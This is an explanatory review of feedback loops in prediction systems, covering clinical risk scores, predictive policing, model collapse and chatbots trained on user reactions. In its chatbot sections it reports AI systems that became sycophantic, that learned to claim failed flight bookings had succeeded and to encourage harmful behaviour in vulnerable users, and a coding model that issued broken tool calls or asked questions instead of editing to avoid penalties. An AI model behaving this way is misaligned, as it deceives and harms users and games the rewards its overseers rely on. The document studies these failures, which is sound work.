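When a clinic uses a cut-off to decide who gets care, retraining can fail to settle on a stable prediction. Suppose a group of patients has a 60% risk of emergency admission without extra care and a 30% risk with it, and the clinic gives the care to anyone whose predicted risk is above 50%. The first model learns from records from before the extra care was offered and predicts 60%. The patients get the care, and 30% are admitted. The next model learns from those records and predicts 30%, so the clinic stops the care and 60% are admitted. The prediction keeps alternating with each retraining, and the patients go without the extra care under every second model. No prediction is correct, because any prediction above 50% leads to an admission rate of 30% and any other prediction leads to a rate of 60%.

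### A stable model may not be the best one

A model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest loss of all models on the data that it produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that it would produce. In the price example, a forecast of 20 is both stable and optimal when $\varepsilon=0.5$. Stable and optimal models can differ when a prediction makes the outcome easier to predict.

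Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. Each toss has a visible mark $X$, which is +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability $\tfrac12+\theta X$, and the true probability is $\tfrac12+\mu X+\varepsilon\theta X$, so raising the predicted probability of heads also raises the true probability. With squared error as the loss, the stable model has $\theta=\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal model has $\theta=\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. The table shows the results for $\mu=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$, on tosses marked +1.

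| Model | $\theta$ | Predicted chance of heads | Actual chance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before release | 0.100 | 60% | 62.5% | 0.2350 |
| Stable | 0.133 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.2322 |
| Optimal | 0.200 | 70% | 65% | 0.2300 |

The optimal model overstates the chance of heads by five percentage points. This exaggeration makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which reduces the prediction error by more than the bias adds. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering* and distinguish it from learning. A shopping site can reduce its prediction error by learning what its customers like, or by steering them towards purchases that are easier to predict.

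The difference between stable and optimal models matters little if the environment responds weakly. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between them is at most $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $L_z$ is the most that the loss can change when a case moves by one unit.

Stability is much easier to check than optimality. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer can test for stability by collecting data under the current model, retraining, and checking whether the result is the same model. To show that a model is optimal, the developer would have to know how every other model would perform on the data that model would produce. A model that no longer changes when retrained may therefore still be much worse than one nobody has tried.

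### Clinical models that look worse because doctors acted

Hospitals use prediction models to change outcomes. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model predicts which patients on a general ward will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. When the predicted risk is high, doctors immediately give fluids and hydrocortisone, a steroid. If the treatment prevents the drop in blood pressure, the prediction counts as a false alarm.

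Suppose the model correctly predicts a 60% risk of low blood pressure for each of 100 patients, and treatment prevents half of the 60 expected cases. Only 30 patients then develop low blood pressure, so the model appears to have overstated the risk by a factor of two. More effective treatment would make the model look even less accurate. A hospital that judged the model on accuracy alone might withdraw a tool that was protecting patients.

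Balcarcel and colleagues recommend recording how consistently clinicians follow a model's recommendations. If they usually do, a drop in accuracy may be a sign of success. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because clinicians could also be following recommendations to treat patients who were never at much risk.

Retraining the model on the new records can make this apparent failure real. Patients with these symptoms mostly did well because doctors treated them, but the records don't identify treatment as the reason. A model trained on these records will predict a lower risk for similar patients, and doctors may then leave them untreated.

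### How SPARRA's developers handled an earlier version's influence

The developers of SPARRA (Scottish Patients At Risk of Re-admission and Admission), a national risk score in Scotland, faced this problem. SPARRA predicts whether a person will need emergency hospital care within a year. Public Health Scotland calculates the scores monthly for about 80% of residents, according to Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*. General practitioners (GPs) can look up their patients' scores and offer help before a crisis.

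In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) built version 4 from the 2013 to 2018 records of about 4.8 million people. On records held back from training, it ranked patients somewhat better than version 3, with an *AUC* of 0.799 compared with 0.781. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who had the outcome than to one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The 50,000 people with the highest version 4 scores included about 4,000 more who had an emergency admission or died within the year than the 50,000 with the highest version 3 scores.

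Version 3 had been in use since 2012/13, so GPs could see and act on its scores throughout the period covered by version 4's training data. Suppose version 3 gave high scores to patients with a certain combination of illnesses, and GPs responded by following these patients more closely, which kept many of them out of hospital. Version 4 would learn that the combination carried little risk. If it replaced version 3, patients with that combination would get low scores and could lose the follow-up that had protected them.

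A patient's medical history affects the chance of admission both directly, through the illness, and indirectly, through the score and the GP's response to it. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) uses a similar causal structure, in which the prediction is a cause of the outcome. Version 3 was trained on data that reflected almost only the direct effect, because earlier versions had covered less than 30% of the population. Version 4's training data reflected both effects combined, so the model estimates the risk that remains after GPs have acted on version 3.

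Repeated retraining would not solve this, even if it converged to a stable model. That model would correctly predict admissions given the care its scores prompt, but to decide who needs help, a GP needs to know what would happen without that care.

In principle, GPs could act on the version 3 score, then check the version 4 score and act again. Version 4 would then be used under the conditions it was trained on. Liley and colleagues judged this impractical and proposed showing GPs only the higher of the two scores. If version 4 underestimates a patient's risk because version 3 had prompted good care, GPs still see the version 3 score and can continue that care. In their tests, this rule slightly worsened ranking and calibration, the match between predicted risks and observed rates.

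Using the higher of the two scores protects against underestimates but produces some overestimates, which take up GPs' limited time. It also keeps a model from 2012 in use indefinitely. A future version 5 would have the same problem, because its training data would reflect GPs' responses to the combined score.

### Harm that leaves accuracy intact

A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a model that predicts death. Doctors may respond to a prediction of high risk by withdrawing life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as predicted.

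Balcarcel and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how retraining can strengthen this effect. ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, is expensive and risky, so a hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on older records estimates a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have also had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital stops offering them ECMO, and they die. The retrained model then estimates a 0% chance for such patients. Even if ECMO has improved enough to save some of them, the hospital's data will never show it.

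van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when a model can harm patients without any drop in its AUC. They imagine a medical centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise using it less. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and from then on treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, those with slow-growing tumours.

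Suppose a model predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, and a new policy withholds radiotherapy from them on that basis. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the policy withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit and continues it for those who would not. Patients with fast-growing tumours then die even sooner, and the survival gap between the two groups widens. As a result, the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than it did before the policy.

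Invented numbers show how large such an effect could be. Suppose half of the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with treatment and 20% without. When the centre switches to the model's policy, overall survival falls from 50% to 40%, while the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

The formal result covers a simple setting with one yes-or-no treatment, one yes-or-no outcome and one patient characteristic with two values. It assumes the following:

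1. Before the model, doctors treated everyone or treated no one.
2. Afterwards they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, and this rule treats one of the two groups but not the other.
3. The proportions of the two groups stay the same.
4. Each group includes some patients who have the outcome and some who do not, both before and after.

Under these conditions, the AUC cannot fall after release if the outcome is a good one, such as survival, and treatment never makes that outcome less likely in either group. If doctors used to treat everyone, the new policy harms the group that loses treatment whenever the treatment was helping them. The AUC then stays the same or improves while those patients do worse, no matter how accurate the model was on past data.

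The reasoning depends on only one group's treatment changing. If doctors used to treat everyone and now treat only patients with a good prognosis, the good-prognosis group's outcomes stay the same. A higher AUC means that the two groups' outcomes have moved further apart, so the poor-prognosis group's outcomes must have got worse. The same reasoning shows what a change in AUC means in each of the other cases.

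| Predicted outcome | Treatment before the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (doctors now treat those likely to do well) | everyone | harm | benefit |
| Good | no one | benefit | harm |
| Bad (doctors now treat those at high risk) | everyone | benefit | harm |
| Bad | no one | harm | benefit |

The sepsis model resembles the case in the bottom row of the table. Doctors begin treating the patients it identifies as high-risk, and those patients do better. Their outcomes become more like those of low-risk patients, so the model's AUC falls.

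In numerical experiments with a range of plausible settings, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1. Withdrawing a moderately helpful treatment from the patients with the worst prognosis was enough to cause this, even if the treatment did not work much better in one group than in the other.

Checking calibration reveals a problem in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours but only 20% of those patients survived. However, the usual response to poor calibration is to retrain the model. The retrained model would predict 20% survival, which would look like an even stronger reason to withhold treatment.

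Good calibration after release isn't reassuring either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is well calibrated both before and after release, then for each group of patients either the treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment had no effect on the outcome. If a hospital introduced a model to improve treatment decisions and its predictions remain as well calibrated as before, the hospital should suspect that the model hasn't changed patients' outcomes.

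These results come from a deliberately simple setting, and the study used no patient data. Real doctors rarely treat everyone or no one, and real models use many characteristics. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table as a way to judge afterwards whether a model that went into use without proper evaluation did harm. They do not recommend it for monitoring new models. Their criticism of current practice does not depend on the details of this setting. They point out that US and European drug regulators ask for monitoring after release, but that their guidance concentrates on predictive performance, which can improve while patients get worse.

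Doctors use prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, partly to avoid burdensome treatment that they expect to be futile. This can be good care, but a high AUC would not show whether the treatment would have been futile.

### Accurate prediction remains possible, but it can be the wrong goal

Economists have long argued over whether a public forecast can be accurate when people react to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such reactions made economic forecasting impossible. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that an accurate forecast exists as long as the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. On a plot of outcome against forecast, with both running from 0 to 1, an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal line where the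 two are equal.

The clinic's 50% cut-off creates a jump in the curve, so no single forecast is correct. Perdomo proved in 2025 that a forecaster can still predict accurately in such cases if allowed to choose at random between predictions. This holds however the outcome depends on the prediction, as long as the outcome stays within a fixed range and the prediction does not change the personal characteristics it is based on.

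"Accurate" has a precise meaning here. Let $x$ be a person's characteristics, $p$ the prediction and $y$ the outcome. A test $c(x,p)$ picks out or gives weight to certain people and predictions, for example women over 60 whose predicted risk is near 30%. The predictions are accurate to within $\delta$ if

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[\,c(x,p)\,(y-p)\,]\,\right|\le\delta$$

for every test in a chosen collection. In other words, none of the tests finds a group whose outcomes are systematically higher or lower than predicted.

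In this method, the forecaster publishes a prediction, observes the outcome, and chooses the next prediction so that past errors on similar cases roughly cancel out. After $n$ rounds, the final model handles each new case by picking one of the $n$ earlier prediction rules at random. Its error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as in ordinary prediction problems where nobody reacts to the predictions.

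This answers Morgenstern, but the open-loop test is still inadequate because the forecaster has to publish predictions and observe how people respond. The early, less accurate predictions also affect real people.

Predictions that are accurate in this sense can still lead to worse care than inaccurate ones, as the clinic shows. Suppose the model gives a randomly chosen two-thirds of the patients a risk of exactly 50%, and the others 50.1%. The clinic treats only those above 50%. The admission rate is 60% among untreated patients and 30% among treated patients, which averages to 50% overall. The predictions therefore pass any test that doesn't distinguish 50% from 50.1%, yet two-thirds of the patients have gone without care that would have halved their risk. If the model predicted 60% for everyone, every patient would be treated and only 30% would be admitted, so the predictions would be wrong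 by 30 percentage points.

Perdomo makes a similar point about prediction error. In his example, an event happens with probability $p+0.01$ if the published prediction $p$ is at most 0.5, and $p-0.01$ if it is higher. Mixing predictions of 0.5 and just above 0.5 is accurate in the sense defined above, but the event then happens about half the time, and the mean squared error is about 0.25, the worst that any fixed prediction could produce. Always predicting 0 would reduce both the event's probability and the error to 0.01. Perdomo shows that for yes-or-no outcomes his method leads to stable models, which need not be optimal.

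Low prediction error is not always a good aim, since a hospital could reduce its error by making deaths more predictable. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe US school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate so they can help those students. If the help works, many of the predictions turn out wrong, as the schools intended.

### How large the effects are in practice

The theory is much stronger than the evidence about the size of these effects. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit records, but they simulated how borrowers would react to the model. They chose sensitivities from 0.01 to 1,000 and found that retraining converged within a few rounds at low values and diverged at high ones. The experiment supports the theorem but does not show how sensitive real borrowers are. The sepsis and ECMO cases illustrate these effects but include no measurements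 of them.

Liley and colleagues had records covering most of Scotland, but they could not measure the effect of SPARRA because GPs across the country had access to version 3, leaving no comparable group without it. Their estimate of the score's benefits assumes that 20% of emergency admissions are avoidable, which suggests a rough limit on the effect. If that share held for high-risk patients and GPs prevented every avoidable admission, a true risk of 50% would appear in the records as 40%. An error of that size could change who gets help, but it would not make the score useless.

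They also trained a model on data up to May 2014 and found that it performed about as well in 2017 as in 2015. This is good evidence that outside changes did little to worsen its performance over that period. We can learn little from it about induced shift, because no GP saw that model's scores.

*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) examines two models in live use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, one of which predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. For two and a half years, the ratio of actual to predicted readmissions showed no significant trend. It may have begun to fall in the last year of the study, which ended in March 2022. Davis and colleagues note that this could mean either better care or a less accurate model, and the ratio alone is not enough to tell which.

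The other model flags patients at risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt within 30 days. In its first year, about one in 19 flagged patients was a true case. In February 2021, the rate fell to one in 136 because the hospital had started using the model on a much broader group of patients. Among the original group, the rate was still one in 22. The largest change in performance in this study therefore came from using the model on different patients, with no sign that the predictions had altered the outcomes.

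Indirect evidence also suggests that feedback is often weak. Balcarcel and colleagues report that few intensive-care models have improved outcomes for patients. If doctors ignore a model, or can do little about what it predicts, its predictions will not change outcomes much. But a model that leads doctors to withhold treatment could do great harm, and the resulting bad outcomes would make its predictions look accurate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend measuring this harm by randomly choosing which caregivers can see the predictions and comparing outcomes between the two groups' patients.

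## When a system learns from data it has shaped

A bank sees repayment records only for the loans it granted. This is an example of *selective recording*, in which a system's decisions determine which events enter the data used to train or score its next version. Selective recording can distort the data even if the system changes nothing in the world except what gets recorded.

Suppose a police department has one patrol for two districts with equal crime, and past records show 11 incidents in the first district and 10 in the second. Each day a program sends the patrol to the district with more recorded incidents, and the patrol records one more there. The first district therefore gets the patrol every day. After 100 days the records show 111 incidents to 10, and the first district appears to have 92% of the crime instead of half.

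A test on recent records would not reveal the error. Patrols went only to the first district over the last 20 days, so every recorded incident is from there, and a model that always predicts the first district gets 20 out of 20.

### An urn model of patrols

Ensign and colleagues published a mathematical version of this argument in 2018. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) reports that their model used a Pólya urn to allocate one officer between two districts. The urn holds a ball for each past record, coloured by district. Each day someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, and the officer goes to the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes in. This rule is less extreme than the one in the first example, because the district with fewer records still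 gets some patrols.

Ensign and colleagues proved that the feedback loop still runs away. If one district has even slightly more crime, its share of the patrols eventually approaches 100%. If the two districts have equal crime, the share settles at a level that depends on chance in the early days. When the first district starts with 11 balls and the second with 10, the first district's long-run share lands between about 32% and 73% in 95% of runs.

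Their correction changes which discoveries enter the record. Let $p$ be the first district's share of the balls, and let $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ be the chances that a patrol discovers a crime in each district. The officer visits the first district with probability $p$, so its discoveries arrive at rate $p\lambda_1$. If each one enters the urn only with probability $1-p$, and each discovery in the second district only with probability $p$, the two colours grow at the rates

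$$p(1-p)\lambda_1\quad\text{and}\quad(1-p)p\,\lambda_2 .$$

Their ratio is $\lambda_1/\lambda_2$ for any $p$, so the urn learns the true ratio of crime. The correction works only if both districts get some patrols. If patrols always go to the district with more records, the other district produces no discoveries, and reweighting cannot supply the missing data.

Residents also report crimes, regardless of where the patrol is. Ensign and colleagues found that these reports weaken the runaway effect but do not remove it. The same holds in the example with 11 and 10 records.

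| What enters the record each day | First district after 100 days | Second district | First district's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One incident the patrol discovers | 111 | 10 | 92% |
| The same, plus one resident's report per district | 211 | 110 | 66% |
| The same, plus four residents' reports per district | 511 | 410 | 55% |

### Whether real patrols behave like the urn

PredPol, which became the most widely used predictive policing software in the United States, divided a city into boxes 500 feet square and told officers which ones to patrol on each shift. It adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, give the predicted rate of crime in box $n$ as

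$$\lambda_n(t)=\mu_n+\sum_{t_i<t}\theta\omega e^{-\omega(t-t_i)},$$

where $\mu_n$ is the box's usual rate and each earlier crime, at time $t_i$, adds a boost that fades with time. If officers' own arrests enter the sum, patrolling a box raises its predicted rate. In 2016 Lum and Isaac fed Oakland's drug-arrest records into this algorithm and found that it would have sent officers disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys show similar drug use across races. But most departments gave such software crimes that victims report, such as burglary and car theft, which puts them in the lower rows of the table.

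Brantingham and colleagues ran a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day officers received a map of 20 boxes chosen by either the algorithm or a human analyst, assigned at random. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analyst's. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but so did the crime there, and arrests per crime were the same or lower. PredPol's founders conducted the research, as The Markup (2021) notes. The trial also provides little evidence about feedback, because the algorithm's and analyst's days alternated in the same streets and both drew on the same accumulating records. Semsar and colleagues point out that the trial was not used to examine where patrols concentrated after long use.

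Jabri (2021), in *Algorithmic Policing*, used a natural experiment in a US jurisdiction of more than a million people. In November 2019, the jurisdiction added two kinds of burglary to PredPol's inputs, which moved some of the boxes the software marked on officers' maps. The software kept computing the old boxes without showing them to officers, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers saw with boxes of similar risk that they did not. Showing a box to officers reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, nearly 30% of the average, and the crime did not move to adjoining boxes.

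When patrols prevent crime, the loop is damping, because the patrolled district's record grows more slowly. Suppose each district in the example would have one reported crime a day without a patrol, a patrol prevents 30% of them, and officers add no crimes to the record themselves. While the patrol is in the first district, that district's record grows by 0.7 a day and the second's grows by 1. On the fourth day the second district's record overtakes the first's, and the patrol moves there. After 100 days the records stand at 95.4 and 95.6.

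Jabri also found some amplifying feedback. Calls about gunshots, which PredPol used as an input, roughly doubled in the boxes that officers saw, probably in part because officers were there to hear the shots or be told of them. This added only about 0.5 records per 1,000 boxes, while deterrence removed 3. There is weak evidence that traffic incidents also rose, but PredPol did not use them as an input in this case. A program that did could behave like the urn, so whether the feedback amplifies or reduces recorded crime depends on which offences the program uses as inputs.

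The loop also depends on officers following the predictions, and many may not have. The Markup examined 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 cities and counties and found that they were concentrated in areas with more Black, Latino and poor residents. But in the 11 places that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had made a prediction that day. Only one department gave The Markup more than a few days of data on how officers responded, and those data were too sparse to trust.

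Simulations find stronger loops than these field studies, largely because of what they assume. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues reported that current algorithms create hot spots even from random crime data. Semsar and colleagues reply that only ten regions could receive officers in that simulation, and that no hot spots formed once the feedback was removed. Their own simulation used real crime locations from Baltimore and ran for 300 days with 40 or 400 officers. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting any given crime there. Patrols became more concentrated over time under both a version of PredPol and hot-spot maps, which show where past crime was densest. PredPol was fairer on average over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster. In some settings the bias was towards over-policing White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what Lum and Isaac had found in Oakland. Crime locations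 in this simulation did not depend on where officers went, so it includes the loop's amplifying effect but not the deterrence that Jabri measured.

For crimes that victims report, the field evidence points towards weak or damping feedback, although none of the studies followed patrols long enough to rule out a slow drift. Ensign and colleagues' proof is still a good reason to expect runaway feedback for offences that officers find by looking. Reports are also a biased sample, since victims in some districts report less, and software that learns from reports will underestimate crime there even if patrols never move. It may be too late for a longer study. R Street Institute's 2026 overview, *What Works in American Policing*, finds that stand-alone predictive policing has largely receded and that vendors now fold prediction into wider products.

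### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbots produce records too, and some become *reward signals*. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's responses with one or more of these signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks give the developer a free signal.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more *sycophantic*, or inclined to please users at the expense of good advice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, describes how the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

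The update combined several changes, meant partly to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

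Changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 2 points above a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering reply 1.5 points higher. If only one new signal is added, the honest reply still scores half a point higher overall, but if both are added, the flattering reply scores one point higher and training pushes the model towards it.

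Before release, OpenAI put the update through its usual checks. Offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. An A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users trying the new model with those of other users, also looked good. None of the checks OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned with its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results than to the testers' unease and released the update.

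The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good.

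OpenAI's account is strong evidence that a test can have the same bias as the reward used in training. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If people tend to approve of agreeable answers, a model trained on their clicks will do well in a test that counts those clicks. Testing more users would have measured their approval more precisely, but would not have shown whether the answers were good for them.

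The account gives weaker evidence about what caused the shift. OpenAI says that user feedback "likely" amplified it, but does not report how heavily it weighted the new signal or any result from training the same update without it. Lambert (2025) suggests in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that OpenAI trained a model to predict clicks and that this predictor was too easy to exploit, but this is an outsider's inference. The episode also covers only one round of feedback. Clicks on earlier versions helped train one update, and OpenAI withdrew it before reactions to that update could train another.

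Sycophancy can also arise without clicks from the public. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes mixed evidence on when in training it begins. Perez and colleagues found it in 2023 in models that had not yet been trained on feedback, but a later attempt to reproduce this on OpenAI's untuned models failed. The paper also cites a test of 11 models, which sided with the user in 48% of moral conflicts, whichever side the user took. The same test found that standard datasets of human preferences reward this behaviour.

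### Experiments on training with user reactions

A Meta experiment includes the comparison that OpenAI's account lacks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to the heart emoji that Meta AI users can attach to a reply. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, so the team first trained a separate model, on a million examples, to predict which replies would. The chatbot's reward combined this prediction, weighted at 0, 0.1 or 0.3 depending on the version, with scores for helpfulness (weighted at 0.7) and safety (0.3).

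In a live A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the middle version received 9.7% more hearts than the version trained without them, and the strongest version received 28% more. Helpfulness scores fell further as the weight on hearts rose, while safety scores fell by similar amounts in both versions. The most visible change was a bubblier tone. When the team gave hearts too much weight, the model began adding sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart to end a conversation warmly, which probably explains why the predictor scored farewells highly. The predictor also gave low scores to some proper refusals of harmful requests, because users rarely give hearts to refusals.

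One test in the same study carried over to deployment well. For each of ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to attract hearts, the team averaged the predictor's scores over a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The averages correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts from real users. An offline test can therefore forecast how people will react, but this one doesn't measure whether the chatbot's advice is good. Han and colleagues recommend using the score only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

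Averages can also hide harm to a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a flight-booking tool failed without the user seeing, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about temptations such as drugs or violence, and some rewarded the model for encouraging them. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to identify them from their background descriptions. It encouraged them and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

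A test of 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance of including none of the vulnerable users. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into the training improved those scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. The users were language models following instructions, and their descriptions made vulnerability easier to spot than it might be in real life. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but they don't measure how often training on feedback from real people does so.

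Some developers now run this loop several times a day. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, a maker of programming tools, turns users' responses to its coding model into rewards and can release a retrained version every five hours. In A/B tests, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

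Selective recording caused one of the faults Cursor had to fix. The model acts by issuing *tool calls*, such as a request to read a file, and Cursor originally discarded every example in which the call was malformed. The model learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The discarded examples could not have rewarded broken calls directly. Presumably, penalties for failing after valid calls made the model less likely to issue valid calls on hard tasks, and it issued broken ones instead because they carried no penalty. Broken calls lost this advantage once Cursor counted them as failures.

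Another fault came from rewarding the model's edits. On risky tasks, the model began asking clarifying questions instead of editing, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. The share of responses with edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks easier to catch than simulation does, because real users want their code to work and complain when it doesn't. This is plausible for programming, where a user soon sees whether an edit runs. User complaints would have helped less with GPT-4o, because many users liked the fault. They also could not help with the broken calls until those failures entered the data.

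### Models trained on text that models wrote

Generative models also produce some of the text and images that developers use to train later models. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that training indiscriminately on this output can cause *model collapse*. As *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises it, rare events in the original data vanish and the model's behaviour narrows.

A model trained on another model's output can lose rare content by chance alone. Suppose a phrase appears in 1% of human documents, a model reproduces that rate exactly, and its successor trains on only 100 of the model's documents. The probability that none of them contains the phrase is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If that happens, later models trained the same way can't learn the phrase either. Real training sets are far larger, but they also include much rarer content, so the same loss can still occur. *Reviewing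 Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) identifies two sources of error besides chance, which are limits on what a model can represent and imperfections in the training procedure.

Keeping the old data changes the outcome. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites the finding that collapse does not occur when synthetic data accumulate alongside real data instead of replacing them. The arithmetic for the phrase shows why. If each new batch of 100 documents joins all the earlier ones, the first synthetic batch makes up half of the collection, the next a third, and the next a quarter. A chance deviation in a batch therefore moves the whole collection less and less. Measured against the variance that a single generation adds under replacement, the total over endless generations is at most

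$$\frac{1}{2^2}+\frac{1}{3^2}+\frac{1}{4^2}+\dots=\frac{\pi^2}{6}-1\approx0.64 .$$

Systematic errors are harder to dilute. Suppose every model uses the phrase 10% less often than it appears in that model's training data. How often later models use the phrase then depends on the recipe.

| Training data for each new model | Phrase's frequency after 100 generations, relative to the original |
|---|---|
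| Only the previous model's output | 0.003% |
| 1% fresh human data, the rest from the previous model | 9% |
| 50% fresh human data, the rest from the previous model | 91% |
| All data so far, with an equal batch added each time | about 66%, and still falling slowly |

This simple calculation fits the theoretical results fairly well. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable when synthetic data fully replace real data, and finds that even 1% real data qualitatively changes the outcome. In the table, 1% real data stops the decline but leaves less than a tenth of the phrase. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* reports that stability depends on a high enough proportion of real data.

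*Context Collapse* cites a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This can be true even if accumulating data prevents collapse, because the two results define collapse differently. Suppose a model trained on a mix of human and synthetic text makes errors on 12% of cases in every generation, while the same amount of human text would have brought errors down to 8%. The error rate isn't rising, so by one standard the model has not collapsed. But *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as doing significantly worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data, and by that standard it may have collapsed.

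By 2026 much of the research had turned to how to use synthetic data safely. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), each training round generates new questions that target the current model's weaknesses, and a strong labeller supplies verified answers. The next model is trained from the same base model on all the verified data so far, so it doesn't start with the previous model's errors. The verification adds information from outside the loop, much as residents' reports do for the police.

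*SynthSentry* points out that the known remedies assume that the developer controls the loop, knows which model produced the data, or has reliable labels. A company that generates its own training examples can meet those conditions, but one that collects text from the open web often cannot, because the pages come from many different models and are not labeled as model-generated.

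## How technical dependencies spread a small fault

Even without a feedback loop, a small fault can do great harm by spreading to working components that depend on the faulty one. Engineers often miss this in testing because they check each component separately, with good inputs and with nothing relying on its outputs.

### Why changing anything changes everything

The model is usually a small part of a machine-learning product. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, says that a mature system might contain at most 5% machine-learning code. The rest collects data, prepares it and passes the results on. The team's rule for such systems was "changing anything changes everything".

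A trained model mixes its inputs, so how much it relies on each one depends on all the others. Suppose a model estimates a room's temperature from two sensors that normally agree, and gives each a weight of one half. If one sensor reads 4 degrees too high, the estimate is 2 degrees too high. If engineers remove that sensor and retrain the model, the other sensor's weight rises to 1, and a 4-degree fault in it shifts the estimate by 4 degrees.

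Improving one part can even make the whole system worse. Suppose three models vote on whether a payment is fraudulent. Each gets 10 payments in 100 wrong, but no two are wrong about the same payment, so the majority is always right. Engineers then improve one model so that it gets only 6 wrong, but each of those 6 is a payment that another model also gets wrong. The majority is now wrong about 6 payments in 100.

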